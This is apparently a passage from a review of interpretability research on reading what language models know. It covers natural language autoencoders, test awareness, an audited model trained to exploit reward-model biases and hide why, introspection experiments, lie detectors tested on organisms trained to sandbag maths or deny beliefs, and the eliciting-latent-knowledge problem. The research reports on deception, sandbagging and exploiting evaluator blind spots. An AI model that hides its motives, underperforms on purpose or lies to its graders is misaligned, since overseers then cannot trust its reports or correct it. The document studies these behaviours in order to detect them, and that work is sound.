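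Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.8), the squared errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained these autoencoders, or NLAs, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The summaries alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The team also used five tests in which they could tell from the text what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test.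 It did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE, so a better reconstruction score does not necessarily mean more informative text when the models differ.

The tests show that the descriptions improve, but not that they are the best way to get the information. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five.

A better argument for NLAs is that they can reveal something nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in the original language.

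The team also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a scoring rule that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the rule. The team took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edited words did not include "odd", so the intervention apparently changed how the model represented the rule, rather than just which words it favoured. But the model's behaviour depended heavily on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

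### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them as tests. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail. Its written reasoning in one transcript did not mention a test, but the NLA's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

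To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 percent on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. It was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

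The low rate in ordinary conversations matters because the counting rule magnifies errors. If 1 percent of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 39 percent of responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as aware.

Nobody can observe directly what the model believes, so the team changed things that ought to affect its beliefs. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they do not measure how often the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's own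 writing, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the sentences that mentioned it.

### Finding a hidden motive

The team also used NLAs to audit a model organism based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of its training text described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in the reward models used for reinforcement learning. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. An automated auditor, also a Claude model, had to discover that the organism was deliberately exploiting known biases.

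Without access to the organism's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

Some details make this result less impressive. The NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained the invented study. It may therefore have partly recalled the study instead of reading it from the activations, though this could also happen when auditing a real model. The team had also changed an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind an NLA provides. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When the auditor could search only the pretraining text, it often found the study almost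 immediately, and the NLA did not help. When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly searched that data, and the NLA raised its success rate.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

If a verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to turn his name into an activation typical of such texts. The reconstruction will then be good even when the text never mentions him. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. The reconstruction score also applies to the description as a whole, whereas *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim is true of the activation.

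Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many invented details in the descriptions for Opus 4.6. The NLA claimed, for instance, that a text about Korean history cited a particular chronicle that it did not cite. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims against the original texts and found several patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations.
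- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one.

The last pattern suggests that false claims can carry useful information for the reconstructor, but it was too weak in individual texts to serve as a reliable check. The evidence also concerns only claims about the text, which people can look up. They cannot check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, and a verbalizer able to draw its own inferences could describe thoughts that the activation does not contain.

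More training may not help. In the Claude models, the share of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased during training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. The paper traces part of the problem to the score, which compares the original activation with a single guess. Suppose an activation is one number. One description leaves −1 and 1 equally likely. Another gives 0 a probability of ¾, and −2 and 2 a probability of ⅛ each. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the two descriptions get the same score although they allow different values. Rewarding descriptions for distinguishing between such sets of possibilities slowed the growth of unsupported detail and kept the descriptions just as useful.

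Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims by extending NLAs in several ways, including reading activations from several layers and positions. They tested whether NLAs could reveal a model's hidden knowledge, detect that a hint had misled it, and detect that it had made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some tests it fell later.

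### Asking the model itself

The simplest way to get a description of a model's state is to ask it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA for measuring whether a model is aware of being tested, for two reasons. A model that gets a follow-up question can process the whole conversation again and detect clues it had missed, and it may not answer honestly. A more basic doubt is whether a model has any access to its own activations. Its description of itself could come entirely from its training text, which is full of people describing their thoughts.

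*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) addresses this doubt with concept injection. The researcher finds a direction for a known concept, adds it to the model's activations while the model processes a prompt that doesn't mention the concept, and asks the model what it notices. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a later version of the test on Gemma-3-27B, in which the researchers ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The model passes only if it reports an injected thought more often when there is one than when there isn't.

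Lindsey found that models sometimes noticed the injected concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports that Claude Opus succeeded about one time in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. With only 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Some models could also distinguish their own text from text a researcher had inserted into their reply. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

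A model could correctly report an injected concept without examining its own state. Steering towards "bread" makes the word more likely in any answer, and it could also make the model more likely to say "yes". Trials without an injection cannot detect such an effect because they involve no steering. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore injects concepts while asking unrelated factual questions, to see whether "yes" becomes more likely there too. It argues that current open models do not introspect.

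Alternatively, the model might notice something odd without knowing that it is internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. They also re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the models might have relied on the input alone. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose making this comparison part of the definition of introspection, so that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

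Other evidence suggests that some models can detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model denied noticing anything, but reading its middle layers through the output table showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt explained how introspection in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Similarly, the small Qwen model that always answered YES to logic questions still had logits that ranked the conclusions well. However, the 32-billion-weight model had limited information about which concept was injected. Across nine equally common concepts, the information shared between injected and recovered concepts rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, while perfect identification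 would give 3.17.

Even a model that can introspect may be unable to report most of its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that only a limited set of representations is available for reports and deliberate reasoning, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed the first year of research on concept injection and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined whether models deny noticing an injection because they have learned to say that AIs have no mental states, and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. The results were "fairly messy", but factors other than introspection could account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. Shiller thinks this generally undermines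 the case for introspection in language models but does not settle the question.

An obvious objection is that the models with the best results are not open. Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, which only the developer has for models such as Claude Opus. Shiller accepts that outsiders cannot directly test the most plausible candidates, but argues that the companies' researchers now have to show that their models really are different.

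## Testing extraction on models that say what they do not believe

Researchers test whether a probe reads a model's knowledge or merely predicts its output by making the model state falsehoods on questions with known answers. If the probe still recovers the right answer, it cannot be copying the output.

### The quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They wrote 12 sets of questions, each with its own kind of error:

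| Question | How Bob decides |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accepts a result whose first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Says yes if it is in the Eastern hemisphere |
| Is this review positive? | Looks for words from a list of positive words |

For "23 + 45 = 78", the model should output "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. The team trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, separately on each set, producing 96 quirky models.

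They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. Testing the probes on Bob's prompts shows which one they learned. The team scored each probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it closed, using the formula that Garg later applied to truth probes. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, closed 89 percent of the gap.

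In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so that probe recovered about three quarters of the gap. The test requires easy-to-hard generalisation in a setting where developers also cannot trust the model's own answers.

Probes on the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer in Bob's prompts, but some on later layers instead predicted what the model would write. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well as at the best layer, when tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

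CCS and a related method based on PCA rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they were less accurate. Each recovered 54 percent of the gap in the harder test. When they learned from all the prompts, as their inventors intended, the figures fell to 15 percent for CCS and 36 percent for the PCA method. Learning from unlabelled hard questions was therefore not their main advantage.

The team also tried to detect Bob's answers without working out which answers were true. They recorded how the probes' outputs at every layer normally varied on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any prompt with an unusual pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, although the team built them without any examples of Bob.

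These results show that a model can keep the correct answer in its activations while writing a wrong one. But many of the prompts ask what Bob thinks, and a model that correctly predicts Bob's mistakes is not lying and has no reason to hide the truth.

### Whether a trained liar is lying

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. Suppose developers train a model to claim the sky is green. The model might know the sky is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. A lie detector should flag only the first case, so a low score on such a model could mean that the detector failed or that the model was not lying.

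Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three families, the original researchers had checked only behaviour, such as whether a model did worse on a test unless the prompt contained a password. In three others, the models might have learned a pattern instead of a belief. One of these three gives hints about a secret word, as do the models used to test activation oracles.

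The evidence was strongest for models trained to assume the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. But an earlier version trained to assume the user was female assumed the user was male in 23 percent of new situations.

Many of the earlier model organisms were built on Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without special training, it falsely confessed to each of four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20 percent of answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent.

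Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. In one earlier dataset, researchers counted an answer as a lie if a model got a question about dangerous science right under neutral wordings and wrong under a harmful one. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34 percent of the supposed lies.

### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

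To build better tests, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each behaviour, they wrote instructions that told the model what to do and what to deny. They recorded its reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the corrected responses without the instructions.

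The behaviours included assuming the user's gender, deliberately failing mathematics questions in English, and giving uncritical praise to anyone who seems to work at Anthropic. One organism was asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. It reasoned that the user was female and wrote the feminine "allée" instead of "allé". When asked directly what the user's gender was, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and replied that it had no information.

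The team kept only responses in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. Because training had taught the models to write such reasoning, the team also checked whether the gender and mathematics organisms acted on their beliefs in new situations. The gender organisms did so in 60 percent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent for Qwen 3.6, and on 94 percent of new problems the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. The team did not run this check on the other seven organisms, so the evidence for their beliefs comes from the written reasoning.

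This way of checking requires researchers to prove that a model believes something it denies, so they must already have some way to detect the lie. They can therefore build tests only from lies that show up in at least one setting, which may exclude the most dangerous ones.

### Four detectors compared

For comparison, the team built a test of prompted lying. They took general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

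They tested four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer, but not the instructions, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- **Apollo probe:** This probe, from 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns to tell activations under honest instructions from activations under deceptive ones. Its score is the average over the words of the answer.
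- **Did-You-Lie probe:** The researcher asks the model whether it lied in its last message and applies a probe to the activation at its "yes" or "no". The probe's training data includes models that deny having lied.
- **Unrelated questions:** The researcher asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie. A classifier looks for signs of lying in the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no".

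The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, the rank correlation between each detector's accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The trend has exceptions, such as the Did-You-Lie probe scoring 0.93 on GLM-4.7 but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the highest-ranked model. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, probably because these models did not write out any reasoning for it to read. They are also among the least capable models, so part of the judge's trend may reflect whether models write out their reasoning rather than how capable they are.

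The results on the trained organisms were much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The judge's scores on prompted lies come from a separate list of results for the two base models. In that list, the Did-You-Lie probe scores 0.93 and 0.88, so the probe's real drop may be larger than the table shows.

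The judge's lead comes partly from the test's design. Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning did not reveal the belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning. It would lose this advantage with a model that reasons without writing its steps down. The team also did not ask any model to hide its intentions from the judge.

### Why the detectors failed

The Apollo probe failed partly because its threshold was misplaced, as with the small Qwen model that always answered YES. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly well (an AUROC of 0.75), but the team had set the threshold to flag only 1 percent of ordinary replies. If, for example, it flagged 5 percent of lies and 1 percent of honest answers, its balanced accuracy would be (0.05 + 0.99) / 2, or 0.52.

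An earlier probe result had also depended on how the threshold was set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in how the original code set the threshold. When they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies.

To test whether the detectors failed because of the training or the kind of lie, the team gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the instructions about the user's gender, without any training. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector 0.51, so both fail on this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained gender organisms seems to come from the training, although the team retrained the probe for each organism.

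Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 percent chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They consider this far out of reach. The weak hope is that a detector could be one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying. Newer work supports the weak hope. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that probes trained on a larger collection of deceptive behaviour can outperform leading models that monitor only an agent's actions.

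The organisms may not resemble a model that learned to lie on its own. They imitate instructed behaviour, they come from two closely related models, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors. Training against a detector could make lies harder to find, so the scores may overstate how well the detectors work.

### Whose belief a probe reads during role-play

When a model plays a character, it is unclear whether a truth probe should report what is true, what the character would believe, or what the model is about to write. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar in 1500. In that role, the models called 41 to 89 percent of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without it. The truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction.

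Ghosh tested whether the role changes the model's answers by changing what the model represents as true. Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the role's effect by between 0 and 13 percent. For example, if a model called 5 percent of the falsehoods true without the role and 65 percent with it, the effect would be 60 percentage points, and removing the directions would lower it by at most about 8 points, to 52.

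Ghosh also placed a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the effect. The role seems to change the probe's reading and the answer by largely separate routes, so this is another probe that predicts well from a direction the model hardly uses.

Steering the model along the truth direction might therefore do little to stop it repeating the scholar's errors. A lie detector that checks for a conflict between the truth probe and the model's answer might also miss the falsehoods, because the two change together.

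The finding comes from a short forum post. Ghosh is fairly confident that the shift occurs in at least four model families, but less certain about the mechanism. He tested only linear probes. As with other ablations, the low percentages show only that these particular directions matter little. The model may use some other representation of truth.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play hardly moved the probes. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B and historical characters such as Charles Darwin, and sorted statements in two ways:

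| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | An invisible aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

Because both statements are false, comparing their scores shows the effect of the character. The probes gave higher truth scores to the falsehoods that the character would accept, but still mostly scored them as false after prompting or ordinary fine-tuning. The models' behaviour was consistent with these scores. For example, a model trained to speak as Darwin claimed that the aether carries light. When the user objected that many experts disagreed, the model stayed in character but largely withdrew the claim.

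Emergent misalignment had a much larger effect. It occurs when training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, makes it behave badly in general. This misalignment raised the probes' scores for many false claims, including claims that excuse historical atrocities. When challenged, the models defended such claims about half the time. A method designed to give models a lasting character had an intermediate effect.

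The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Both found a shift towards the character's views, and a probe's score for a falsehood can rise without crossing the line between false and true. The studies also used different characters, models and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain statements and applied them to chats. In Llama, the probes transferred only at the deeper layers, so probing an earlier layer could give a different result.

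If training changes what a model represents as true, two contradictory answers do not prove that it lied in one of them. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a detector that assumes one fixed set of beliefs would then give misleading results.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A truth probe can fail even when the model has had no special training and been given no explicit role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to simple questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers. After a few examples, the probe scored the false answers above the true ones.

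This probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule that out, the team added opposite-day prompts to its training data, still labelled by what was true. They then measured how well the new probe separated the answers over longer conversations:

margin = sum over the questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −3.

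In one conversation, the chatbot gradually began to claim that it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed about the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. This reversal appeared in almost every layer where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model.

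The team inserted these conversations as if Gemma had written them. A conversation that Gemma actually took part in had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting a role that the conversation suggests. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes a related problem with traits such as assertiveness, which models represent differently depending on the character they are playing.

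The quirky models seem to show the opposite, since their middle layers kept the correct answer when Bob's name was in the prompt. But those models had been fine-tuned to answer wrongly when they saw the name, while Gemma had read a long conversation in which the chatbot itself made the false claims. A probe that stays accurate despite a simple cue to answer falsely may still track the false claims in a longer conversation.

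Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A developer who tested a probe mid-conversation with basic science questions would not notice that it had reversed true and false on the subject under discussion, because it would still classify the science questions correctly.

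## Why correct answers do not prove that a reader reports what the model knows

A developer can test a reader only on questions with known answers, so even a perfect score doesn't show how the reader will answer the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why this makes it so hard to get a model to report what it knows. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

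### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, such as closing a door and then locking it. It searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted images look good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and rig the camera to keep showing it.

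To predict those reassuring images correctly, the system has to work out that the thief will rig the camera. This information is in its activations but not in the images it outputs. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them.

The developers therefore train a reader to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the system's activations, using cases in which people can tell what happened. Two kinds of reader would fit this training data equally well. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", finds the system's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The second, which they call the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the predicted images.

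| What happens | What the camera shows | Translating reader | Imitating reader | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves an obvious glass copy | Glass copy | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and rigs the camera | Diamond | No | Yes | No |
| The diamond stays, but the camera shows an old image | Empty stand | Yes | No | No |

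The two readers disagree only on cases where people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly. More training examples of the first three kinds would not help tell the readers apart, because both already get them all right. If a few cases of the last two kinds got into the data with the wrong labels, they would favour the imitating reader, which reproduces people's mistakes.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

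Better labels can rule out some readers that imitate people, but not all of them. Suppose one person secretly rigs the camera and then labels the result correctly, while everyone else is fooled. A reader that imitated an ordinary viewer would disagree with these labels. But a reader could instead imitate an unusually careful viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would match the labels and still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

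Other remedies leave the labels alone and try to make training prefer the translating reader. One is to penalise complexity:

penalised loss = error on the training questions + λ × complexity of the reader

The number λ sets the weight of the complexity penalty. Since both readers have the same error, the penalty favours the simpler one. That should be the translating reader, because an imitating reader has to contain a model of how people reason. For the counterexample, suppose imitating a person takes 1,000 units of complexity and translating the concepts of a small system takes 50. A much larger system might represent the vault as a vast number of particles, or in terms that have no human equivalent. Translating its concepts could take 5,000 units, while imitating a person would still take 1,000, so the penalty would favour the imitating reader.

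A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues consider this one less decisive. The system has already done most of the computation needed to figure out what happened, and a translating reader can reuse it. If the training questions are hard enough, that saving might always make translation faster.

Another proposal is to reward a reader for answering early in the system's computation. If the system works out events in order, a translating reader can answer as soon as the system has represented the theft, while an imitating reader apparently has to wait for the final images. The counterexample is a careful thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but the thief is not yet certain to take it. A reader that answers "yes" as soon as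 it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer earlier than a translating reader, and its answer will be wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

We could also compare a reader's answers across situations. Two break-ins might differ only in whether the thief leaves a visible scratch on the camera. A reader that reports a theft only when there is a scratch is probably imitating people. But a reader could also learn to give whatever answers pass the checks people can devise. Consistency did not single out truth in Contrast-Consistent Search either, since many other features satisfy it. How hard it is to pass such checks depends mainly on the people who designed them, so for a complicated enough system, passing them could be easier than translating what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive,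 and that some consistency check may still give honest answers a large advantage.

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works on systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples are therefore deliberately extreme, and show that each remedy can fail but not how often it would. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50 percent. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered, according to its *ELK prize results*.

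### What the causal diagrams prove

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to restate the problem. Arrows in these diagrams lead from causes to effects, and each variable is a fact about the world, a decision by the AI system (the agent) or a reward. In one example, an agent answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Arrows lead from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the agent's answer. No arrow leads from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of sunshine and cannot check answers about it.

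Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ:

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

The probabilities come from the agent's own diagram. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, cloud 0.3 and fog 0.1 is honest if it answers "sunshine", even on a foggy day.

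They prove that honest and true answers coincide for a capable enough agent, provided that its observations settle the answer. This condition is demanding because, as their proof shows, the observations must make the right answer certain. Three weather measurements will rarely make it certain whether the sun is shining.

The other results concern mistakes by the evaluator who grades the answers. Suppose an engineer grades an agent's claims about whether code is correct. If the engineer makes random mistakes in 10 percent of cases, the agent still earns the most reward by giving its honest best guess. But if the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug, the agent earns more by saying that code with that bug is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes of this kind during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest.

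Their impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would approve. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so an agent that pursues the second has a perfect record. A training procedure that might return any agent with a perfect record might therefore return this one.

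The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the training procedure does not favour any of the agents that behave identically. Real training methods reach some solutions more easily than others. The theorem shows only that rewarding behaviour cannot guarantee honesty under this assumption, and it does not estimate how likely dishonesty is. It also does not rule out methods that use agents' activations to choose between those that behave identically, although such methods need separate evidence that the chosen agent is honest.

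Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes cases where the system's concepts differ from people's, which is the problem that made the complexity penalty fail. The results about capable agents and learnable mistakes also require that the agent's answers do not change the world in ways that affect its reward. That is reasonable for a reader that only answers questions, but not for a system that also locks the vault's doors.

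### What would count as a belief

The definition of honesty takes for granted that an agent has beliefs. In a real language model, researchers would first have to find them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief. They are the philosophers who had earlier shown that truth probes fail on negated statements. Each standard is a matter of degree, and each would require something different of a truth probe:

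| Standard | What the probe would have to show | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is right about settled facts that the model should know | What most people believe |
| Coherence | It gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, the same verdict on a paraphrase, and fitting verdicts on "A and B" | What is true in an imagined world |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for cities, numbers and every other subject | What a well-informed person would say |
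| Use | Changing what it reads changes the output as a change of belief should | What the model expects people to write |

Accuracy is hard to test on the questions that matter most. Researchers can't use a claim such as "humans have free will", because they don't know whether it is true. They can test coherence without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs should not include both "the number is even" and "the number is odd". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context often changes a probe's output.

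To show how one could test whether a model uses a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief to choose. The test is harder to apply when the model's goal is unknown. A model that misleads people also needs accurate beliefs, but changing them would affect its answers differently.

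Use is also the most helpful standard for telling the vault's two readers apart. A reader that imitates people's conclusions can be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and uniform across subjects, because those conclusions are too. But the system needs to represent where the diamond is in order to predict the images, and it does not need to represent what a viewer would conclude. Changing its representation of the diamond should therefore change the predicted images. Language models are a harder case because they learn to predict what people write. Representing human opinion helps them do that, as does representing truth, so a probe for either could meet this standard.

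Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may contain nothing that meets all four standards. If so, they think describing models as having beliefs would be much less useful. A reader might still predict something valuable about a model, but it would have no single set of beliefs to report.

### A sentence that no probe can classify

Even with an ideal model and perfect training data, a truth probe cannot be right about every sentence. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, bases an argument for this on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Jansma applies the same idea to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE":

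| Output of the probe | Is the sentence true? | Is the probe right? |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | No, because the output is not FALSE | No |
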